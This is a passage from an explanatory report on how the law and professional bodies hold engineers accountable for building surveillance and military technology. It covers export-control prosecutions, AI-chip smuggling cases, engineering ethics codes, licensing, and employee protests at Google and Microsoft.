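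The government-contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine pilot drowned because he could not escape from a crashed helicopter. It protects a supplier from claims over a faulty design if the US government approved reasonably precise specifications and the equipment met them. The supplier must also have warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about. A company whose targeting software misidentifies farmers as fighters might struggle to meet these conditions. An army can specify an acceptable error rate, but neither the army nor the company may be able to specify in advance which people a trained model will misidentify. If an engineer hid bad test results, the company would probably lose this defence.

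The state secrets privilege allows the US government to withhold evidence that would endanger national security, and courts sometimes dismiss the whole suit as a result, however strong the other evidence is. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit voted 6–5 to dismiss a claim that Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, had planned CIA flights that took prisoners to be tortured. Salim's case got further partly because a Senate report had already made much of the CIA's programme public, and the government did not ask the court to dismiss it. Someone harmed by a classified AI system is more likely to have their suit dismissed, as the Jeppesen plaintiffs did, than to get as far as Salim.

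### Who would pay

Even when victims win against an individual, that person may not pay, because employers commonly indemnify their staff, which means covering their legal costs and any damages. In California, where Cisco's engineers worked, the law requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer through doing their jobs, even if they were following an unlawful instruction, unless they believed at the time that it was unlawful.

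An engineer who builds a tool for persecution could make the company pay if they trusted the legal department's assurances, but under this exception they could lose that right if they wrote to a colleague that the project was illegal and carried on. Even then, the company might choose to pay, if only to keep a potential witness on its side. Insurance is less dependable, since California does not allow insurers to cover deliberate wrongdoing.

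Governments sometimes promise indemnity too. In 2007 the CIA agreed to indemnify Mitchell and Jessen's company and its employees, and by 2014 it had paid more than a million dollars under the agreement, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Nobody has disclosed who paid for the 2017 settlement. If the agreement covered it, American taxpayers compensated the prisoners instead of the two designers.

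## Export-control and sanctions cases against individuals

Under export-control law, a government can prosecute someone for sending a controlled product abroad or giving a foreign customer technical help without a licence. It does not have to show what the customer did with either, or that anyone was harmed. Sanctions require even less proof, because officials can freeze a person's assets without a trial. American prosecutors have used export law to imprison an engineering professor and to collect nearly $1.7 million from three men who ran hacking operations for the United Arab Emirates.

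### Technical help as an export

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department's arms regulations cover military equipment on the Munitions List and related technical data and services. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rules for dual-use products (including advanced AI chips), software and know-how.

Emailing a controlled design to a customer abroad counts as an export, and so does showing it to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory. Under the arms regulations, helping a foreign army to design, operate or repair a weapon is a "defense service" that requires a licence. Engineers who write software, train users or repair equipment can therefore break these laws directly, so no one has to prove that they aided another person's crime.

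Export controls mostly exempt published information and basic research, so a developer who posts a face-recognition program online for anyone to download may commit no export offence, even if a secret police force uses it.

### Knowing the facts and knowing the law

The Commerce Department's definition of knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning more. Unlike the Rome Statute's definition, it expressly includes wilful blindness.

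For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove wilfulness, which means that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful, even if they did not know the exact rule. The law firm McGuireWoods (2014) explains that someone who does not know an item is on a restricted list still acts wilfully if they know that exporting it is illegal. Under both the arms and the dual-use statutes, each violation carries a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

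This test can give odd results when the customer is a violent police force. An engineer who knows officers will torture people with the product's help, but sincerely believes the sale needs no licence, lacks the mental element for an export crime. That element is present in a colleague who thinks the officers are harmless but knows the sale needs a licence and goes ahead without one.

Civil penalties do not require wilfulness and can reach twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026 the Bureau announced a penalty of that size, $252 million, against Applied Materials for shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China, according to Gerut (2026) in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. Cadence Design Systems agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million and admitted that employees had transferred chip-design technology to a Chinese university that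 the US government links to nuclear and military simulations.

Companies have had another advantage over their staff. In 2014 the Justice Department had a policy of not prosecuting companies that fully reported their own violations, but the policy did not cover individuals. A firm could protect itself by reporting an engineer's unlicensed work, while the engineer could still be prosecuted.

### Professor Roth's drone research

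J. Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to control small military drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas. *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Sixth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, describes how he came to share the research. Roth was a consultant to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, which held the contract, and owned a small part of the company. He proposed two graduate students as assistants. At first only the American student worked with the controlled data, but the Chinese student, Xin Dai, eventually gained access to the project's weekly reports.

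Roth then tried to replace Dai with an Iranian student. The university's export-control officer told Roth the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it abroad. In May 2006 Roth travelled to China to lecture, carrying a printed report, a flash drive and a laptop with project files. Nobody opened the files there, but Roth had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account.

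A jury convicted Roth of 17 offences in 2008, and he was sentenced to four years in prison in 2009, according to the National Law Review. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The judges held that prosecutors only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. This was not hard to show, because he had signed a subcontract acknowledging the export controls.

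He also argued that the research was not yet military because the next step was to test it on a commercially available aircraft. The court rejected this too, since the controls cover every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone. An engineer who builds an early prototype of a weapon therefore cannot argue in defense that someone else will finish it.

Roth's conviction is legally sound, but his sentence depended little on harm. There is no indication in the ruling that China or Iran used the data against anyone.

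### Project Raven

Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, the former US operatives whom Loujain Alhathloul sued, worked on Project Raven, a hacking operation for the United Arab Emirates. CyberPoint, an American contractor, initially staffed the project under a State Department licence. From 2016 the three men were senior managers at the Emirati company DarkMatter. They worked there without a new licence, although their former employer had repeatedly told its staff that they would need one.

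According to the Justice Department, they supervised the development of "zero-click" systems, which can break into a phone without its owner opening a link or a file. DarkMatter employees used these systems to break into devices around the world, including in the United States.

In September 2021 the three men settled charges of conspiring to break export-control law and to commit computer hacking and fraud. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if the men kept to certain terms for three years. Baier had to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. They also accepted a lifetime ban on US security clearances and a ban on hacking jobs, but none went to prison.

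The settlement is the best evidence in this area that technical specialists can be personally liable for helping a foreign state spy on people. The specialists in this case were also managers, so it is less clear what would have happened to a junior programmer on the team.

Reuters reported in 2019 that Raven had spied on critics of the Emirati government before and after the move to DarkMatter. The export charge covered only the unlicensed period. If the report is right, people whose work the US government had licensed spied on some of the earlier targets in much the same way.

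### The rule on "U.S. persons"

Most export controls apply to products, but one American rule applies to people, even when they handle nothing from the United States. The Export Compliance Training Institute explains that a "U.S. person" is a citizen, a permanent resident, a protected individual such as a refugee, or a company registered in the country. Individuals remain covered when they live abroad.

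*Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the current online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires US persons to get a licence before supporting foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes in specified places. They also need a licence to support military-intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and the Bureau normally refuses. Support includes "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" these users. An American programmer in Shanghai could therefore break the law by doing an ordinary job for one of them without a licence.

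In October 2022 the Bureau applied this rule to advanced chipmaking in China. Within days ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

The current version is narrower and applies only to people who authorise deliveries, carry them out, or service the equipment, so it covers a repair engineer but not a clerk who prepares the shipping papers. It also exempts employees of companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer. An American at ASML can now service the machines without breaking this part of the rule, while an American doing the same work for a Chinese company may need a licence.

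The chipmaking clause also says people should check public information, the product's capabilities, market data, and the customer's own statements about how the product will be used. Few laws describe an individual's duty to inquire in such detail, but this duty covers chip production, not what the police will do to people.

The rule does not cover ordinary police forces, because "military-intelligence" means the intelligence organisations of armed forces. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed extending the rule to "foreign-security end users" and adding two controls on facial-recognition technology. A summary on JD Supra quotes the proposed definition as bodies with authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force", and others that perform similar functions. A companion proposal would have added foreign militaries and more intelligence services.

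The public comment period closed on 27 September 2024. The rule in force on 13 August 2026 still contained neither extension, so it did not require an American engineer to have a licence to work for a Chinese police force.

The proposal would have come much closer to regulating help with state coercion, but its definition was very broad, since officers who investigate burglaries can also arrest people. Officials would have had to separate ordinary policing from persecution licence by licence. That is difficult, but a licensing office can demand contracts and technical details that a junior engineer may never see.

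### AI-chip smuggling

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the Justice Department's announcement of a Florida case, lists China's military plans and its use of AI for surveillance among the reasons for the controls. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any smuggled chip ended up in a surveillance system.

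| Case | Alleged or admitted dealing | People accused | Reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 Nvidia chips sent to China; two further shipments stopped | Two owners of a sham property company, a distributor's owner, and a man on a student visa | Charged |
| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of Nvidia chips | A trader, Alan Hao Hsu, and the heads of two technology companies | Hsu pleaded guilty; the others were charged |
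| Zheng, Kelly and English, March 2026 | Failed orders for servers through Thailand | A marketing executive and two business partners | Charged |
| Super Micro, from March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers bought through an intermediary | A co-founder, a general manager, a broker, and a fourth person added later | Broker pleaded guilty; co-founder pleaded not guilty |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | 74 servers sent to China | Nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro | Charged |
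| California, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | A technology company's owner | Arrested |

The largest of these cases concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Prosecutors say the accused deceived inspectors with thousands of non-working replicas and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). On 8 December prosecutors added Shuwei Shao as a defendant (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

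Most of the accused were traders, owners or executives, and none of the known accusations involves designing chips or writing software. Brian Raymond, one of the Florida defendants, comes closest to being an engineer. Fortune (2025) reports that he called himself chief technology officer of Corvex, an AI company, on LinkedIn, but the charges concern chips supplied through his own distribution business. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) describes the Nvidia employee in Taiwan as a manager accused of authorising the chips' release. It does not give the jobs of the two Super Micro employees.

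Engineers have been punished for arranging illegal exports themselves. In 2021 the electrical engineer Yi-Chi Shih was sentenced to more than five years in prison over a scheme to export microwave chips to China. According to the Justice Department, he used a company he controlled to channel Chinese money into making the chips.

Smugglers often leave unusually strong evidence that they knew they were breaking the law. When Matthew Kelly drafted a pitch mentioning Chinese buyers, his partner Stanley Zheng allegedly replied "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", according to Gerut. Zheng then allegedly told Kelly that nobody could use their conversation as evidence. An engineer who customises software for a police customer with a manager's approval has no reason to write such messages, so prosecutors would find it harder to prove that the engineer knew a licence was missing.

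Maximum sentences are a poor guide to what people receive. By the Justice Department's figures, the maximum sentences on the counts against Hon Ning Ho, one of the Florida defendants, total 330 years. Another defendant, in California, was sentenced in June 2026 to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### European rules and FinFisher

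Article 5 of the European Union's dual-use export regulation (2021/821) requires an exporter to get a licence for surveillance technology that is not on the control list if the authorities warn that the customer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a purpose through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

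The cyber-surveillance clause in the EU's dual-use regulation covers only items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". Phone spyware fits this description well. A records database that police search by religion may not, because its designers could have made it for ordinary administration. The regulation's separate rule on technical assistance concerns weapons and certain military uses, so an engineer who only advises a police force on improving a system it already owns could fall outside both rules.

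In May 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, a Munich-based spyware group, with selling surveillance software to Turkey without an export licence. The early-2015 contract with Turkey's intelligence service was worth about five million euros. The prosecutors allege that the managers used a Bulgarian company to conceal the sale. The offence carries up to five years in prison.

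Four campaign groups and news organisations started the case with a criminal complaint in 2019. Two years earlier, researchers had found FinFisher's spyware on a fake website aimed at supporters of a Turkish opposition march. This helps explain why the complainants cared about the sale, but the alleged crime was selling the software without a licence. The charges are against managers, not the programmers who wrote the software. They do not depend on the 2021 clause, because the EU had required licences for this type of software since the start of 2015.

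### Sanctions and visa bans

The United States can sanction a foreigner who has never visited the country. In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Tal Dilian and Sara Hamou of Intellexa, along with five companies. In September it added five more people and another company. The Treasury can freeze sanctioned people's assets in the United States, and Americans may not do business with them without permission. Foreign banks often close sanctioned people's accounts to avoid trouble with the US authorities. An American engineer who knowingly works for a sanctioned spyware company can commit a crime even if the engineer is not sanctioned.

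All seven people were owners, managers or administrators. The Treasury could act quickly because it did not have to prove a crime in court before naming them, but this gave them less protection than a trial. They could challenge the decision in court or ask the Treasury to reconsider it.

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on three of them: Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi. A US official said they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Less than two months later, the Athens court convicted Hamou over the Predator attacks. The two decisions are compatible, because sanctions are meant to change future conduct, while a conviction punishes past conduct. But sanctions are a weak substitute for a verdict when officials can lift them without a public hearing, and the people whose phones Predator attacked had no say in lifting these.

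The State Department can also refuse visas to people involved in the misuse of commercial spyware. In April 2024 it announced restrictions on 13 people who had taken part in developing and selling spyware or were close relatives of those who had. Programmers could be among them, but the department did not publish the names. Other engineers therefore cannot learn much from the restrictions about where the legal limit lies.

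### Licensed work and work for one's own government

Export cases can move much faster than cases about torture or war crimes. The arrests over Super Micro's servers came less than a year after the alleged shipments of April and May 2025, while the Amesys case has taken well over a decade. Export prosecutors have less to prove. They must show what was exported, where it went, that it lacked a licence, and that the accused knew the deal was illegal. They do not need evidence of torture from abroad, and the invoices are often in their own country.

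Governments also have a stronger interest in these prosecutions, because export laws protect their military advantage and their control over foreign policy. The laws can prevent abuse when a licensing office refuses a dangerous sale, but whether an engineer has broken them depends heavily on who the customer is:

| Customer for whom an American engineer adds a search by religion | Result under the rule on US persons |
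|---|---|
| Chinese military intelligence | A licence is necessary and the Bureau will normally refuse it |
| An ordinary Chinese city police force | This rule does not apply, though product controls or sanctions may |
| Chinese military intelligence, with a valid licence | The work is lawful under this rule |
| A US government agency | This rule does not apply |

In all four cases, the search could help officers persecute people. A licence would not be a defence to complicity in persecution, but it would remove a prosecutor's simplest charge. The rule also expressly protects American contractors who support foreign military intelligence as part of an authorised US programme.

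Work for one's own government usually involves no export, so export authorities have no reason to require a licence. The programmers who wrote the Xinjiang app were Chinese employees supplying Chinese officials, and an American who builds deportation software for ICE also serves a domestic customer.

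## Professional codes, licensing and discipline

Export law doesn't cover engineers who work for their own government, but a professional code could, because it applies whoever the customer is. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a society for computing professionals, and the IEEE is an engineering association that grew out of electrical engineering. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed American engineers, such as those who approve the plans for bridges. All three codes put the public's welfare first but differ in their advice about a harmful project.

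### What the codes tell an engineer to do

The ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (ACM, 2018) gives the most useful guidance on state coercion. It tells computing professionals to avoid creating systems that "disenfranchise or oppress people", forbids discrimination by religion or ethnicity, and allows them to use personal information only for legitimate ends. An engineer who adds a search by religion so that police can round up a minority breaks all three rules. But the code does not ban weapons. It requires anyone who builds a system intended to cause harm to ensure that the harm is "ethically justified", so one engineer could cite this clause to defend a targeting system and another to oppose it.

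The ACM says that a professional's ethical judgment "should be the final guide" in deciding whether to take an assignment. It also says that when misuse is predictable, the best option may be not to build the system.

Under the IEEE code, members agree to put public safety first, protect privacy, avoid unlawful conduct and "disclose promptly" anything that might endanger the public. The code has no clause on refusing work or on loyalty to employers.

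NSPE requires its members to serve each employer or client as "faithful agents or trustees", but to put public safety first. If an employer insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards, members must notify the authorities and withdraw. This rule works better for a bridge with weak supports than for a surveillance system, which can meet every technical standard and still help police persecute people. It would have applied to Topf and Sons' concentration camp ovens, because they broke German rules on cremation. But the engineers would have had to report the ovens to the government whose SS had ordered them.

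The codes' other reporting rules are also weak when the authority that would receive a report is the customer, as the obvious authority was in Xinjiang. ACM says it may be necessary to "blow the whistle" if leaders ignore a risk, and it lifts the duty of confidentiality for evidence of a violation, but only for disclosure to appropriate authorities. NSPE tells engineers who are overruled when life or property is in danger to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority.

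NSPE's ethics board has also considered the case of an engineer who objected to unsatisfactory plans and wasted public money when safety was not at risk. According to EZ-PDH's *Ethics for Professional Engineers*, a training course that reprints the opinion, the board treated going to the authorities as a right of conscience and warned that the engineer might suffer consequences for it. Whether the law protects such an engineer from dismissal is a separate question.

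| | ACM | IEEE | NSPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Avoid harm; do not build systems that oppress people | Public safety, health and welfare come first | Public safety, health and welfare come first |
| Refusing work | Own ethical judgment decides | No clause | Withdraw if plans break engineering standards |
| Reporting wrongdoing | Report risks; whistleblowing may be necessary | Disclose dangers promptly; no retaliation against people who report violations | Notify employer and other authorities if overruled and life or property is at risk |
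| Loyalty to employer | Confidentiality, with exceptions | No clause | "Faithful agents or trustees" |
| Whom it binds | Members, though it addresses everyone in computing | Members | Members; state rules bind licence holders |
| Who hears complaints | Ethics committee, then ACM's Council if contested | Hearing board, then board of directors | State licensing boards |
| Worst penalty | Expulsion | Expulsion | Loss of licence, under state law |
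| Known discipline over work on state coercion | None | None | None |

### How the societies handle complaints

ACM's enforcement procedure, as posted online in August 2022, normally requires a complaint within 180 days of the violation, though the head of the ethics committee can accept a later one. If a member contests a penalty, the full Council can impose it only if three quarters of its members vote for it. ACM can decline any complaint, including one already the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation, so it could have set aside a case like Amesys.

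The IEEE (2022) bylaws allow five years to file a complaint, counted from the discovery of the misconduct if nobody could reasonably have found out sooner. The difference from ACM's deadline matters when the work is secret. Human Rights Watch published its analysis of the Xinjiang app more than a year after the release of the version it studied. If a programmer of the app had belonged to both societies, a complaint based on that analysis would have missed ACM's normal deadline but met IEEE's. To uphold a complaint, an IEEE hearing board must find a violation by a two-thirds vote, and the directors must confirm it by the same margin.

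NSPE does not judge disputes and refers complaints to the state boards that license engineers. Some of its state branches can discipline members. For example, the *Operating Procedures* (2021) of the Michigan society, MSPE, treat a breach of the code as grounds for discipline. But the serious penalties come from the state boards, which can revoke a licence. The boards mostly deal with problems such as negligence and engineers approving plans they did not prepare.

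ACM has publicly described one expulsion in detail. In June 2021 its Council voted unanimously to revoke the membership of Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida, and banned him from its publications until 2036. According to *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, he had given a student the names and scores of their paper's reviewers and had the student draft favourable reviews for the reviewers to post. *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (Xconomy, 2018) quotes Don Gotterbarn, who led the work on the 2018 code, as saying that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous code, but that "it didn't happen a lot".

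ACM can handle cases regularly when the misconduct concerns its own journals and conferences. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 82 new claims in the 2025 financial year, 62 of them about authorship or plagiarism. A separate board handles these claims. The editors already have the disputed papers, whereas a complaint about police software would require records from a company that has no duty to provide them.

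No cases about state coercion are publicly known, but this is weak evidence that there were none. ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023) says that ACM's policies generally favour releasing information only to people who need to know. A secret reprimand cannot deter other engineers or show them what conduct is unacceptable.

Expulsion would also do most programmers little harm. A ban on publishing can damage a professor's career, but a programmer at a surveillance firm may never have submitted a paper and would keep their job. IEEE's power to support engineers may be more useful. Its directors can publish findings in favour of an engineer whose livelihood is at risk because they followed the code, or support them in a court case on a point of ethical principle.

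### The experiment with ACM's code

A code could influence engineers' decisions even if no one is punished for breaking it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined being the lead developer at a fictional company and responded to 11 ethical dilemmas, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". About half, chosen at random, saw ACM's code and were told it was the backbone of the company's culture. The others were told only that the company had strong ethical standards.

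The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code (43 per cent) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not (38 per cent).

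The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A rough calculation from those figures gives a 95 per cent margin of about 19 percentage points either way, so the true effect on the professionals could range from 13 points fewer willing to cheat to 24 points more. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether ACM's wording adds anything to a general appeal to behave well, and the results showed no sign that it does.

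None of the 19 students who afterwards mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The students were not randomly assigned to these groups, and those who follow the news may also be more cautious. Still, a well-known example of what happened to a company and its customers may influence people more than a list of principles.

Choosing an answer in a questionnaire is much easier than refusing a manager. The participants risked no salary or visa and had no colleagues waiting for their code. McNamara and colleagues point out that Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities. A questionnaire might record such people as ethical because it asks what they would choose, not what they would do if overruled. It can also miss that a published code may make refusing easier for an engineer who already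 wants to refuse, even if reading it did not change their mind.

Later research supports the doubts about codes but has not settled the question. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review, cites several studies that suggest guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software practitioners, attributes part of the problem to codes that give too little guidance for daily work.

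In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. To reduce defensive answers, they asked about ethics only after asking which companies respondents had applied to. Respondents who objected strongly to military uses of their work but had applied to a company with military contracts, such as Amazon or Alphabet, were shown the conflict and asked to explain it.

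Most respondents cared more about pay, location and workplace culture than about ethical issues. Some said they needed the money or that no employer was clean. One wrote that they "will take an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". The final-year students and recent graduates all came from institutions that taught some AI ethics, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the teaching helped. The sample was also small and not representative, but the study does suggest that many people accept a conflict with their own values before they enter the industry, when no manager has yet pressured them.

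### Doctors and psychologists who worked for the state

Doctors and psychologists, unlike programmers, need a licence to work, and a board can revoke it. Their record shows how much licensing helps to hold professionals accountable when their employer is a state.

The South African activist Steve Biko died in 1977 after police beat him in custody. Two government doctors, Ivor Lang and Benjamin Tucker, had examined him and failed to get him proper care. The country's medical council at first decided to take no action against them. Other doctors went to court, and in 1985 the judges ordered the council to hold an inquiry. It reprimanded Lang and struck Tucker off the register. A licensing body can therefore punish someone for serving a state's security forces, but this one acted only when a court forced it to, eight years after the death.

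In 2002 the American Psychological Association (APA) changed its ethics code so that psychologists who could not resolve a conflict between the code and the law could follow the law or another "governing legal authority". The change resembled the defence of superior orders that the Nuremberg courts had rejected, and the APA did not correct it until 2010. In 2005 an APA task force, most of whose members had military or intelligence ties, concluded that psychologists could ethically assist in national security interrogations.

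The APA later hired the lawyer David Hoffman to investigate. His report, published in July 2015, found that APA officials had colluded with the US Defense Department to keep the association's guidelines no stricter than the department's own. A main motive was to please the department, an important employer of psychologists. According to Hoffman, the officials had good reason to suspect that interrogators were abusing prisoners and avoided learning more. He also found that the APA's handling of ethics complaints had protected prominent national security psychologists. Some of the people he criticised disputed his findings and sued for defamation.

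Complaints to the licensing boards also failed. In 2011 the Texas board dismissed one against James Mitchell, the CIA contractor whom former prisoners later sued in *Salim v. Mitchell*. The APA had told the board that it would expel a member who had done what the complaint alleged, but Mitchell had already left the association. New York's licensing office refused to investigate John Leso, an army psychologist who had helped plan interrogations at Guantánamo, saying that this work was not the practice of psychology. A judge dismissed a challenge to that refusal because the challenger lacked standing. The Ohio board took no action against Larry James, another army psychologist who had served at Guantánamo.

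An engineering board could easily reason like New York's. It might decide that choosing whom to flag for arrest is policy rather than engineering, even if an engineer wrote the rule.

The APA had more success in August 2015, when its governing council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. Within months the US military, citing the new policy, withdrew psychologists from much of their work with detainees at Guantánamo. The ban probably worked because it named a specific activity, unlike the instruction to "avoid harm" that had been in the APA's code throughout the years of abuse, and because the military wanted psychologists in good standing with their profession.

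### Why most programmers have no licence

In the United States, each state licenses engineers mainly to protect people from dangerous structures and equipment. Many states exempt engineers who work for a manufacturer or other industrial company, because the company is responsible for its products. Most programmers would therefore not need a licence even if their state recognised software engineering as a branch of the profession.

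Texas recognised software engineering as a licensed engineering discipline in 1998. ACM opposed licensing soon afterwards, arguing that software engineers did not yet agree on what a competent practitioner must know, and that a licence would give the public false assurance. The national council that writes engineering exams nevertheless introduced a software exam in 2013. Only 81 people had taken it in five sittings by March 2018, when the council announced that it would drop the exam. The last sitting was in April 2019.

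Few people will take a hard exam for a qualification their employers don't ask for, so the low numbers are not evidence that licensing software engineers is a bad idea. Governments were also reluctant to ask for it. In *Board Update*, Golden (2017), the head of NSPE, described efforts to weaken or abolish engineering licences as part of a broader political trend.

### Should AI developers need a licence?

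In the 2025 article *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would also develop technical standards together and police their own profession. This is meant to give engineers some independence from their employers.

Licensing would weaken the excuse that someone else would build the system anyway. If only licensed engineers could approve software that selects people for arrest, and one refused because the police wanted to target a minority, the firm could not give the job to an unlicensed programmer. A licensed replacement would risk their career by approving it. That same risk would give the first engineer a reason for refusing that even an unsympathetic manager would understand.

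Required signatures would also reduce the problem of many hands. NSPE's code allows one engineer to take responsibility for coordinating a whole project if qualified engineers sign each technical part. At a surveillance firm, a signed approval of the religion field would show who accepted it, and the signer could hardly deny having seen it. Managers might pick the most compliant engineer to sign, though, so the signer would need access to the contract and protection from dismissal.

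ACM's old objection about competence is still partly valid, because knowing how to train an accurate model is different from knowing whether police will abuse it. An exam could test technical skill fairly well, and it could test whether an applicant knows the rules on persecution, but not whether the applicant would give up a salary to follow them. A broad licensing requirement could also shut out students, independent researchers and people who publish models for free, most of whom have no police customers. It would be more sensible to require a licence only for people who approve systems for arrest, detention or attack.

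Self-policing is the weakest part of Sharma's proposal, given Hoffman's finding that the APA protected psychologists from complaints. A board for AI engineers would need members who do not depend on government contracts, the power to demand company records, and a way for victims to appeal if the board refuses to investigate. Without these, it could protect engineers in the same way.

The most serious objection to licensing AI engineers is that governments control licences. In a country with independent courts, a licensing board might defend an engineer who refuses to help with persecution. In China, the government that ordered the Xinjiang platform would also decide who could work as an engineer, and could take away the licence of anyone who refused.

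## Refusal, resignation and whistleblowing in AI companies

Few software engineers have a licensing board to support or punish them, so those who refuse to work for a state agency mostly depend on colleagues, the press and employment law. In 2018, Google's staff had the best-known success after learning that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Roughly 4,000 signed a petition and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. They asked Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology", according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. Google did not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

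The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. The protesters had won a written ban on weapons and surveillance in Google's principles, but Google removed it less than seven years later, in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Hossam Nasr, who worked on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, says he did not know at first that the Israeli military was using it. He helped start a staff campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, to end Microsoft's work for the Israeli military. In October 2024 he organised a vigil on the company's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft dismissed him by phone the next day, according to In These Times. It dismissed more protesters in 2025, including four in August after demonstrations at its headquarters. Microsoft said they had seriously breached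 company policies and created safety concerns.

That same month, the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft, which had said in May that it had found no evidence of the Israeli military using its technology to harm people in Gaza, ordered a second review. In September it disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its president, Brad Smith, said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

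The campaigners had protested for months, but they got part of what they wanted only after the newspapers published specific evidence. The reporters used leaked documents and sources inside Microsoft, so employees who talked in secret probably did more to stop the service than those who protested openly and lost their jobs. The protests may still have made the reports harder for managers to ignore.

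### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon may not be free to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 they signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Its terms reportedly forbid them to shut down the services or deny them to particular government bodies (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). Google says the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. Training materials leaked in 2022 showed that the tools available to Israeli ministries, including the defence ministry, could detect faces and track objects.

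In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and California to demand that it drop the contract. Google dismissed about 50 people, saying they had disrupted its workplaces, and kept the contract.

If the reported terms are accurate, even an executive who agreed with the protesters could not cut off a single abusive unit without breaking the contract, so staff would have had to object before Google signed. The clause also weakens any assurance from managers that the company will step in if something goes wrong. An engineer on the project should take that into account.

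### The resignations at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team asking how they could do "AI for good" without mentioning Nimbus. A senior manager refused to let her raise it in a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels, but those containing the word "genocide" were removed under a policy against aggressive language, Breese reports.

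In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including at least 20 directors and vice presidents, urged the company's chief executive to reject all classified military work. They argued that this was the only way to ensure that nobody used the company's AI for extremely harmful purposes. Google signed a classified contract with the Pentagon anyway. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) lists Google among eight companies with such agreements.

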